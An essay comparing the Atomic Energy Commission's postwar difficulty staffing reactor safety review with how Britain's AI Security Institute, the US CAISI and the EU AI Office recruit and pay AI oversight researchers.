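The War Department began planning the peacetime control of atomic energy in 1944. Its proposal, the May-Johnson bill, reached Congress in the fall of 1945 and implied military control. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) recounts that the bill's supporters hoped to pass it quickly, but atomic scientists and others protested and demanded extended hearings. The Senate then set up a special committee under Brien McMahon of Connecticut, which drafted a new bill. President Truman signed the resulting Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946. It put civilians in charge and gave the armed forces a liaison committee.

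Scientists campaigned again in early 1947, when senators attacked David Lilienthal, Truman's choice for chairman. Lilienthal had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. The Federation of American Scientists urged the Senate to confirm him, according to *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972). Senator Arthur Vandenberg feared that rejecting him would lead to "the wholesale retirement of our scientists" from the atomic program.

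The campaign is good evidence that many scientists cared who controlled atomic energy, but weak evidence that they wanted to work for the new agency, because a physicist could lobby for civilian control for a few months and then go back to his laboratory.

### Permission to pay more

The Act let the Commission hire people and set their pay without regard to the civil service laws, "to the extent the Commission deems necessary". It also fixed the general manager's salary at $15,000 and the division directors' at $14,000. A division director therefore earned about 40 percent more than the median industrial PhD in his early fifties earned in 1948, and almost three times as much as the median college physicist. Few professors can have faced a pay cut.

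Wallace Sayre, a professor of public administration at Cornell, studied how far the exemption could go. After talking to the Commission's lawyers, he concluded that it allowed a completely separate personnel system, although its wording suggested that Congress had exceptional cases in mind. He recommended creating such a system. Robert Bacher, the physicist among the commissioners, thought, like many scientists, that the civil service encouraged industrious mediocrity.

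Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, objected in March 1947 that the Commission's general counsel earned $14,000, $4,000 more than the assistant attorney general. Lilienthal replied that the work demanded the best talent at any cost. Hickenlooper still thought the Commission was undermining the civil service with a power meant for exceptions.

His complaint made Carroll Wilson, the general manager, reluctant to raise the subject of salaries with Congress again. The law allowed higher salaries, and by that summer promising candidates for field manager would not come for $14,000. When the Commission finally raised the subject, Hickenlooper seemed satisfied with a letter explaining the problem, and Wilson quickly hired two of the people he wanted.

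### Who took the senior posts

Truman's five commissioners were Lilienthal and Bacher, along with a businessman, an investment banker and a newspaper editor. Bacher had recently returned to Cornell. He had opposed Army control of Los Alamos during the war, so civilian control probably made it easier for him to go back to government.

The commissioners inherited 38,000 contractor employees, about 4,000 civilian government employees and more than 2,000 military personnel. The Commission could legally have hired the contractors' scientists itself. It kept the contracts because changing them would have caused long delays, and none of the commissioners felt strongly that government should do the work directly.

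Wilson was 36 and had about a dozen people in Washington when he began to look for senior staff. Hewlett and Duncan describe how he fared in 1947:

| Post | Result |
|---|---|
| Director of research | James Fisk of Bell Laboratories accepted on January 15 |
| Director of military application | The Army would not release the first choice; a colonel took the post after two months of negotiation |
| Director of security | The leading candidate declined in March; Wilson appointed an admiral in August |
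| Director of engineering | Vacant until August, when Wilson appointed the man who had been recruiting for it |
| Manager, Oak Ridge | Several candidates declined; an airline vice-president accepted |
| Manager, Hanford | A shipyard vice-president accepted after some persuasion |
| Manager, Chicago | No outstanding candidate; Wilson named an acting manager |

Fisk, the most distinguished scientist on the list, had been Wilson's roommate at MIT. The candidates who would not come for $14,000 were being recruited to manage large sites, and at least the two who eventually came were business executives. Pay therefore seems to have mattered more in recruiting managers than scientists. Hewlett and Duncan also attribute the recruiting difficulty to Oak Ridge's isolation and the number of problems there.

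Candidates also had reason to hesitate to leave good jobs that spring, because they could not be sure who would be running the Commission a year later. The Senate did not confirm the commissioners until April, and by July Congress was considering six bills to reorganize the Commission. Some of the bills' supporters wanted to give the program back to the Army.

### Oppenheimer's part-time committee

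The Commission had much less trouble finding part-time advisers. Its General Advisory Committee first met on January 3, 1947, with J. Robert Oppenheimer as chairman. The other eight members included Harvard president James Conant, Caltech president Lee DuBridge, and the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi. All nine had taken part in the wartime program, unlike most of the commissioners.

The members met about every two months and kept their regular posts, as members of the President's Science Advisory Committee later did, so they gave up little by joining. Rabi, who had advised Los Alamos without leaving the radar laboratory, could again help without moving.

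Its members worked hard when they met. Their meeting on July 28, 1947, lasted almost fourteen hours, part of which they spent drafting a public statement that significant nuclear power was decades away, because uranium was scarce and nobody had yet developed a reactor that produced more fuel than it used. The commissioners were dismayed. Lewis Strauss, the investment banker, feared that Congress would refuse them money, and he persuaded the group to put off a decision until October.

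Conant and Oppenheimer could insist on that statement because they had other careers. A full-time official whose budget depended on public enthusiasm might have hesitated to write it. Hewlett and Duncan think the committee's prestige and experience even limited the Commission's freedom of action.

But the committee met too seldom to follow daily operations, and Fisk could delay proposals he thought impractical. Its members also had their own interests. When scientists at Oak Ridge discussed a merger with the new Brookhaven laboratory, some feared that Rabi, who was influential at Brookhaven, would dominate the combined laboratory.

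### The "Brake Department"

Fisk was slow to act on some proposals, including one for a committee to study the danger of building reactors near cities. The Commission created the Reactor Safeguard Committee in June 1947 with the physicist Edward Teller as chairman. Teller recalled that it was "about as popular—and also as necessary—as a traffic cop". Friends who wanted faster progress called it the Committee for Reactor Prevention and teased him about working in the Commission's Brake Department.

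Teller's committee could not learn from accidents, as carmakers had done, because a single reactor accident might endanger a whole city. It therefore used this procedure:

1. The designers imagined the worst accident their reactor could have.
2. They designed equipment to make sure it could not happen.
3. The committee tried to think of something worse.
4. If it found a plausible accident that the designers had missed, it judged their analysis inadequate.

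The committee's first engineer told Teller that safeguards should rest on experience and not on theory. He resigned after one meeting, citing other duties.

The Commission asked the committee only for advice on how dangerous a reactor was, and the commissioners decided for themselves whether the danger was worth accepting. In 1953 they merged the committee with another that studied reactor sites to form the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards.

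### A full-time staff, eight years later

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors and made the Commission responsible for both encouraging and regulating them. Members of Congress had considered creating separate agencies for the two jobs but decided against it, partly because the agencies would have had to compete for the few qualified people.

The new work soon became too much for part-time reviewers. The original committee had met 20 times in six years, but its successor met seven times between the spring of 1954 and April 1955, and its subcommittees also met. That April the Commission created a full-time hazards staff. Alfonso Tammaro, the official who had to supervise it, said he did not need the extra responsibility.

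The hazards staff soon moved to a new division under Harold Price, the lawyer in charge of licensing. Within a year of the move, it grew from two professionals to 14. By the end of 1955 Price's division had 143 people, 58 of them at Oak Ridge, but most did other work, such as processing licenses for nuclear materials.

Price first brought in his two leading safety reviewers on leave from their employers. Rogers McCullough, a chemist who chaired the Safeguards Committee, took leave from the Monsanto Chemical Company from late summer 1956 to mid-1957. Clifford Beck, who headed the physics department at North Carolina State College, also came on leave but agreed by the end of 1956 to stay permanently. Both had worked on building reactors. Beck had started the project that produced the first licensed university reactor, and in 1947 McCullough had tried to save a plan for a power reactor at Oak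 Ridge.

A recruit who takes leave gives up less than one who resigns, because he can return to his old job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a professor would lose $1,000 a year in pay and other benefits by reviewing reactors. The mission and the job's other attractions must be worth $1,000 a year to him if he can take leave, but $4,000 if he must resign a post whose security he values at $3,000 a year. Beck's decision to stay suggests that he found the work better than he had expected, or that Price's offer improved.

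### The Fermi reactor review

The most important early test of the reviewers was a proposal from a group of companies led by Detroit Edison. They wanted to build a reactor, later named after Enrico Fermi, on Lake Erie about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. It would be a fast breeder, which produces at least as much nuclear fuel as it consumes. Liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water, would carry away the heat.

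Three part-time members of the Safeguards Committee began to study the design in March 1955: Harvey Brooks of Harvard, Manson Benedict of MIT and Donald Rogers of Allied Chemical. The companies that wanted to build the reactor had the support of 42 utility, manufacturing and engineering interests, and they could evidently attract part-time experts too. Their consultant was Hans Bethe, who had led a division at Los Alamos.

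A reactor is safer if its chain reaction slows down as the core gets hotter. In the Commission's small experimental breeder in Idaho, the reaction had sped up instead under certain conditions. On November 29, 1955, scientists there ran a test that they knew might melt the fuel. The operator misunderstood a signal and began a slow shutdown instead of a fast one, and part of the core melted within two seconds. Later analysis attributed the problem to fuel rods that had bent in the heat.

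The companies applied for a construction permit in January 1956. At a meeting in March, one of their physicists described three possible accidents. He estimated that the first would release as much energy as five tons of TNT, but he had not yet calculated the energy of the other two.

The full committee met on June 3, and McCullough sent its conclusions to the Commission's general manager three days later. The committee had found no facts or calculations showing that the reactor was unsafe, but it had too little information to be sure that the reactor could run at that site "without public hazard". It doubted that the companies could get the missing data in time unless the Commission expanded its own research on breeders.

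Mazuzan and Walker write that the letter shocked the companies and stunned the Commission even more, because it criticized the Commission's own program. The reviewers had found a gap in knowledge but could not order the experiments that would fill it. Neither could Price's full-time staff, since another division controlled safety research.

The Commission issued a conditional construction permit that August. Its rules allowed such a permit if the Commission had reasonable assurance that the company would supply the missing information later. Labor unions challenged the permit, and in 1961 the Supreme Court ruled in the Commission's favor.

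### Why so few scientists worked there full-time

Low pay does little to explain the difficulty of recruiting scientists, given the salaries the Commission could offer. It explains more of the difficulty with site managers, some of whom came only after the Commission improved its offer.

Security investigations were a more serious deterrent. The Act of 1946 required them for everyone who worked for the Commission or its contractors. The FBI was supposed to finish each one in about four weeks but soon took six or more, and one Brookhaven employee was suspended for four months during a case. Lilienthal thought that refusing a physicist clearance amounted to giving him a police record.

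Few people faced that outcome. Two lawyers who studied the system in 1947 expected 74,000 clearances that year and about 250 cases with damaging information, or roughly one in 300. Suppose losing a clearance would cost a physicist $50,000 over his career. If he puts his chance of losing it at one in 300, his expected loss is about $170, too little to affect his choice of job. If he has a Communist brother and puts the chance at one in five, his expected loss is $10,000. The investigations could therefore strongly deter some people while hardly affecting most.

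In March 1947 the commissioners read an FBI file on Oppenheimer reporting that his brother had been a Communist and that his wife had a radical background. They kept him as an adviser after Conant and Vannevar Bush told them that General Groves had known all this in 1942. In 1954, when Strauss was chairman, the Commission held a hearing that covered some of the same facts, along with Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb, and refused to restore his clearance. The physicist Henry Smyth cast the only vote in his favor. Other scientists could conclude that the government might reopen an old case at any time, and that part-time advisers were no safer than employees.

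Even so, the investigations cannot easily explain why a scientist would prefer building reactors to overseeing them, because contractors' employees with access to secrets needed the same clearance. They better explain why some scientists chose unclassified university research. The hazards staff also grew sevenfold soon after Oppenheimer's hearing.

Prestige is a more specific explanation. Teller's friends were joking, but nobody made such jokes about weapons designers. A reviewer also spent most of the time reading other people's reports, while a reactor designer could do experiments. But this was only part of the problem in 1947, because the laboratories were losing people too. The physicist Eugene Wigner left Oak Ridge for Princeton that summer, and Oak Ridge's laboratory had no leader.

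The Commission's double role may also have made oversight less attractive. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over its safety work, has described the agency's military, promotional and safety functions as in many respects "inseparable and incompatible". In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby warned that the "great hazard" was that unnecessary regulation would kill atomic power at birth. A scientist who wanted to protect the public might doubt that such an agency would listen to him. But the dispute over the Fermi reactor did not deter McCullough, who joined the staff within about three months of writing his letter on it.

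The simplest explanation for the tiny safety staff is that the Commission hardly tried to recruit one before 1955. Once Price had posts to offer, he filled them fairly quickly. This suggests that the shortage was partly the Commission's own choice, though it does not show that Price could have found a hundred reviewers as good as Beck.

### How well did the part-time experts do?

William Mitchell, the Commission's general counsel, told Congress in 1955 that the agency's "extraordinary reactor safety record" owed much to the committee's strict standards. He was praising his own agency, and a good record with a few government reactors over a few years could also reflect luck. The Fermi letter is better evidence because it shows that part-time reviewers examined a design the Commission wanted to support and told it that nobody knew enough to call the reactor safe.

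The committee's members could be frank partly because their careers lay elsewhere. But the public could not use their advice, because the Commission treated the committee's reports as internal documents and did not routinely show them even to the congressional committee that supervised it. McCullough made the two groups less distinct when he spent a year on the staff while still chairing the committee that was supposed to review applications independently, and some of its members were uneasy about this.

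## What can governments offer the people they need for AI oversight today?

Britain now pays its most senior government AI researchers almost twice the base salary for their grade, but leading AI companies still pay far more. These researchers work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. AISI had about 200 staff in 2026, more than 100 of them technical, according to its job advertisement, *Director AISI*. AISI's American counterpart has about an eighth of its budget. Unlike either of them, the European Union's AI Office has legal backing.

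### How Britain hired its first researchers

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled that the pace of progress had surprised even the company heads. The government had set aside £100 million for a taskforce to help Britain adopt safe AI, and in June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. That September it renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its role in evaluating risk, according to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2023). Within months, the taskforce had moved from a partly promotional purpose toward oversight.

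When Hogarth arrived, the science department employed just one AI researcher, he recalled in an update from the AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI was then called. He recruited from universities and companies. In September 2023 the UK government announced that Yarin Gal would become research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford. David Krueger, another academic, would help plan the research. By the end of October the research team had tripled in size and had a combined 150 years of experience in frontier AI research, according to the second progress report by Hogarth (2023).

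By May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute had more than 30 technical researchers. Its leaders included Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind; Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor; and Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI and became the institute's chief technology officer.

In its October 2023 report, the Frontier AI Taskforce called persuading leading researchers to join the government the "hardest challenge" it had faced. It noted that pay for machine learning researchers had "ballooned", but it did not see pay as the only obstacle, since it also mentioned the prestige of the leading AI organizations and the chance to learn there. The chairman was reporting on his own progress and may have exaggerated the difficulty to make his success look greater, but the complaint fits the salaries that companies were offering.

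### A faster way into the civil service

Britain normally hires civil servants through open competition. This was too slow for AISI, whose candidates were used to starting a job about a week after applying. In 2024 AISI took the problem to Britain's Civil Service Commission, which regulates this hiring. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the solution.

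The law lets the Commission exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. The Commission gave AISI "Class Approvals", which let it hire a small number of people for specified kinds of work without a separate decision on each case. AISI had to give candidates technical and behavioral interviews and report on how it used the exemption. The Commission monitored the results, then raised the limit on hires, and it has since offered the same arrangement to other organizations. It publishes all exceptions above a certain grade.

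The AI Security Institute's selection process is still demanding, and candidates for a research post can expect a screening call, a research interview, a technical assessment, a behavioral interview and a final interview with senior leaders. But the institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas, whereas its other staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Many AI researchers work outside their home country, so this probably widens its choice of candidates considerably.

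### What AISI pays

The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement for researchers who try to defeat the safeguards on AI models, gives the full pay scale. The application deadline is September 30, 2026.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
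| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance lets AISI pay researchers much more than the base scale without changing the scale for everyone else. But AISI's pension contribution of 28.97 percent applies only to the base salary. At Level 7 the contribution is about £21,600 a year, which brings the whole package to roughly £166,600.

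The top rate has not changed recently. An earlier advertisement, in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, also listed Level 7 at £145,000, with a base salary of £68,770. The base has since risen by £5,835 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount, so a researcher at the top got no raise in take-home pay, only about £1,700 more in pension contributions if the contribution rate was the same.

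Leaders of the AI Security Institute do not necessarily earn more than its researchers. In 2026 the institute advertised for a director at £100,000 to £162,500, so a director at the bottom of the range would earn less than a Level 5 researcher. The director leads on policy, national security and operations, and runs the institute as an equal partner with a chief research officer.

The rest of the offer is unusual. Researchers get access to several companies' models before release, plenty of computing power, and opportunities to publish. They can pursue their own research ideas without having to turn them into a product. AISI also promises direct influence on how governments and companies handle AI, and lists "a sense of mission, urgency, responsibility for success" among the qualities it looks for. For someone who wants safer AI, that influence is part of the mission, while the models and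 computing power belong in A, the job's other attractions.

### How large is the pay gap?

In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity. This person would lead its work on measuring and preventing severe harm from its models, which makes the job one of the closest private counterparts to running AISI.

At an assumed exchange rate of $1.35 to the pound, $555,000 is about £411,000. AISI offered its director at most £162,500, which is about 40 percent of that salary and about £249,000 a year less, before equity. Someone qualified for both jobs who took the AISI job for two years would give up roughly £500,000, and probably much more if OpenAI's shares rose.

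Few people face that choice. The OpenAI job was in San Francisco, where salaries are higher than in London, and it required more technical leadership than the AISI director's post. A young researcher choosing between AISI and a British university might earn more in government. At the other extreme, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He was describing a rival's offers, and at most a handful of people can have received them, but no government allowance could come close to that amount.

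Jobs at AISI and at AI companies serve much the same purpose, as jobs at NASA and its contractors did, so the mission helps AISI recruit a researcher only if she thinks she can serve it better in government. She might, for example, value independence from a company's commercial interests or the ability to compare several companies' models.

### Who has left, and what AISI can make companies do

Leung is the best-known departure from AISI's early leadership. At the end of September 2026, she gave up her full-time posts as AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes this to personal circumstances. She stayed on at AISI as vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. By late November, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were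 AISI's directors, and they published a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

Another departure caused a political dispute. Matt Clifford, who had advised an earlier prime minister on AI, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in the summer of 2026 and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it on AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, told the AI minister in a letter of September 4, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), that holding both roles was a clear conflict of interest. She asked whether some conflicts were too serious to manage by having the person step aside from particular decisions. Clifford had resigned from ARIA by September 7, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026), though Onwurah said questions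 remained.

Clifford's case shows that public service can offer experience that a company will later value, and the government doesn't have to pay for it. This helps recruitment, but it also gives officials a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they may want to join.

AISI itself depends on those companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that AISI has no legal power to demand their models. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days. The interruption was short, but it showed that a foreign government could take away early access to models, which is one of the main things AISI offers researchers.

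In response to the wider risks, British ministers announced an additional £120 million on October 24 for AISI's testing, research and work on technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The money could pay for more researchers or computing power, but it does not give AISI a right to see a model.

### The American center's unstable leadership

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In the fall of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and companies voluntarily let it test their most capable models.

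The center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House committee has unanimously approved a bill that would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs about $100 million. He proposed that amount in an amendment, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the center needed.

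The center has also struggled to keep a leader in 2026:

- In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days.
- In July his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*.
- In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by The Information.
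- In November the center still had no permanent director. It had also stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said the White House had asked its staff to report informally to one of its offices, according to an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the center's October move necessary. Critics fear that political officials could alter or suppress its findings, while others think that being closer to the President could bring it more attention and money. Both could happen. A scientist who wants to influence a decision about releasing a model may prefer to work near the White House, but one who wants to publish awkward results may not.

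CAISI's work resembles AISI's. It advertised for technical staff to test American and foreign models, track the progress of AI and assess threats to national security. It used a direct-hire authority, which lets NIST skip the usual ranking of applicants, because NIST had a "severe shortage of candidates". The appointment could last up to four years. Recruits had to report their finances within 30 days of starting and every year afterward.

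A possible one-year trial may put recruits off. The job would end after that year unless someone certified in writing that keeping the person advanced the public interest. Because the agency may also consider its own needs, a researcher who leaves a company for this job risks losing it for reasons unrelated to her performance.

CAISI has several other ways to bring people in. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, from December 2025, lists guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits as well as federal jobs. The center also has an office in San Francisco, so an engineer at a leading AI company might be able to join without moving.

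In October 2026 the White House created a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to study AI's risks and opportunities. It has 120 days to report (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), so its findings are due around the beginning of February 2027. The task force may recommend a larger testing agency, but a temporary group that writes a report can't replace people who test models every week.

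### The EU's powers and its pay scale

The European Commission set up the AI Office in 2024 to supervise the most capable general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. By 2025 it had more than 125 staff, including technologists, lawyers, economists and policy specialists. The act, as passed in 2024, gives the Commission power from August 2026 to demand information from developers, fine them and evaluate their models.

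These powers give the office's recruits more authority than those at Britain's AISI, which could attract a researcher who is tired of asking companies for favors. But AISI has more freedom in hiring and pay. It can hire almost anyone and offers researchers a technical allowance. The EU office recruited many of its first technology specialists as contract agents, temporary employees on the EU's fixed pay scale, and normally had to hire EU citizens.

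### American schemes to recruit AI experts

The US government has tried several times since 2023 to recruit AI experts, mostly to help agencies use AI. Few of these recruits were meant to judge the companies that build it.

| Scheme | Main work | Who pays | Ties to companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI talent surge, 2023–2024 | Adoption, with some policy work | Federal agencies | Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules |
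| Army's Detachment 201, June 2025 | Adoption | The Army, for part-time reserve duty | Members keep their company jobs |
| US Tech Force, December 2025 | Adoption | Federal agencies | Companies can lend managers on leave and may hire recruits afterward |

President Biden ordered the talent surge in October 2023, and a year later the White House counted more than 250 hires. Some worked on using AI to speed up permits, while others advised agencies on AI spending or wrote rules for the government's use of AI. The US AI Safety Institute was founded around the same time, and in April 2024 it named Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety. Christiano had run alignment research at OpenAI and then founded a nonprofit, and his appointment shows that the government could attract at least one leading specialist.

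President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. He also turned the U.S. Digital Service, a White House team of technologists, into the Department of Government Efficiency. The next month, 21 of its staff resigned together and said they would not use their skills to compromise government systems. Most were not AI specialists, but they left over the work they would have to do rather than their pay, at a time when many technology companies were cutting jobs.

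The Army's scheme requires much less time. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in the reserve: Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. They were to advise the Army for about 120 hours a year. Like the dollar-a-year men, they could serve without losing their company salaries. This arrangement is tolerable when they explain how an army might use AI, even though their companies sell to the government. It would be much harder to defend if they were testing their own employers' models.

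The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, announced the US Tech Force in December 2025. It planned to hire about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two years at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year. About 25 companies, including Apple, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, agreed to consider the recruits for jobs afterward. For a recent graduate, the salary is good and the program may lead to a job at a famous company, so joining requires little sacrifice. The offer is less attractive to the experienced researchers a testing agency needs. Its upper figure is close to the 2025 ceiling of $195,200 on most federal civil service salaries.

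The prospect of a job at Google does little harm while a recruit builds a system for processing tax forms. If he moved to CAISI and tested Google's models, that prospect could divide his loyalties, the same problem the dollar-a-year men raised.

### What AI company employees say they want

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the US government. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

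The signatories risked something, since a slowdown could reduce the value of their shares and some employers might resent the letter. The number who signed anyway suggests that concern about AI's public consequences is common among people who build it. But signing a letter is far easier than giving up a salary. If one signatory in ten would accept a government post, that would be about 110 people, roughly as many as AISI's technical staff, but one in a hundred would be only 11. The letter is not evidence of which figure is closer, and many signatories may lack the skills a testing agency needs.

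Oversight work outside government has attracted people who left AI companies and people who could have joined them. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the nonprofit that became METR, which measures what AI models can do and how they might escape human control. In Britain, Apollo Research developed alongside AISI and studies whether models deceive their users and developers.

The choice to join a nonprofit is harder to read as a judgment on government. A nonprofit can set its own salaries, hire quickly and publish without a minister's approval. Someone who prefers METR to CAISI may want any of these things, and may also think that government cannot do the job well, which would be a more serious problem for recruiters than a low salary. Cavanaugh and Camilleri list American nonprofits among AISI's growing competitors.

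Officials' public statements also give some idea of their motives. Leung, who had moved from OpenAI to government, told The Star that what kept her up at night was the speed of the technology compared with that of the institutions that had to respond. That worry is a good reason for such a move, but she was speaking to a reporter as a senior official, and few in that position would have talked about model access or career prospects instead.

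### Is pay the main barrier?

Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, thinks pay is a large part of the recruiting problem. At a House hearing in July 2026, he said that experts in testing AI could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted CAISI to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", which he said would take more resources. A short tour would limit the income they gave up, as it did for ARPA's first director.

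The argument for higher pay is strongest for the most experienced people, who have families and mortgages and may be able to earn several times the public salary elsewhere. An agency sees only the applicants who have decided they can live on what it offers. If its best potential recruits never apply, it may conclude that pay is no obstacle because its staff don't complain about it.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri are more optimistic about the British case, writing that AISI has brought top technical talent into government despite lower salaries than the private sector. They cite the Civil Service Commission's account of its own hiring scheme, which shows that AISI could hire specialists quickly but not how good they were compared with those who turned it down. AISI's growth is more persuasive. It went from one researcher in the department to more than 100 technical staff in about three years, including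 some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, even though it paid far below the top company rate.

Besides appealing to mission, AISI nearly doubled the base salary for its most senior researchers, shortened its hiring process and gave them access to models they could not have seen at a university. These all came at roughly the same time, so we can't tell from AISI's growth which mattered most. AISI could learn more from its own records by comparing the reasons people gave for declining its offers before and after each change.

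Pay also does little to explain why the American center has no director. The man it hired in April had accepted a government salary, and the administration fired him. Frequent changes of leadership make every other job there less attractive, because recruits cannot know who will be in charge, whether their work will be made public, or whether they will be kept on after the trial year.

The center's small budget would limit hiring even if hundreds of qualified researchers accepted its present salaries, a point the debate about pay ceilings tends to miss. If each technical employee cost $300,000 a year, including benefits and computing, the center's whole $10 million budget would cover 33 of them. If Congress let the center spend twice as much on each employee to compete with companies, without raising its budget, it could employ only 16. Obernolte's $100 million would cover 333 employees at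 the lower cost or 166 at the higher one.
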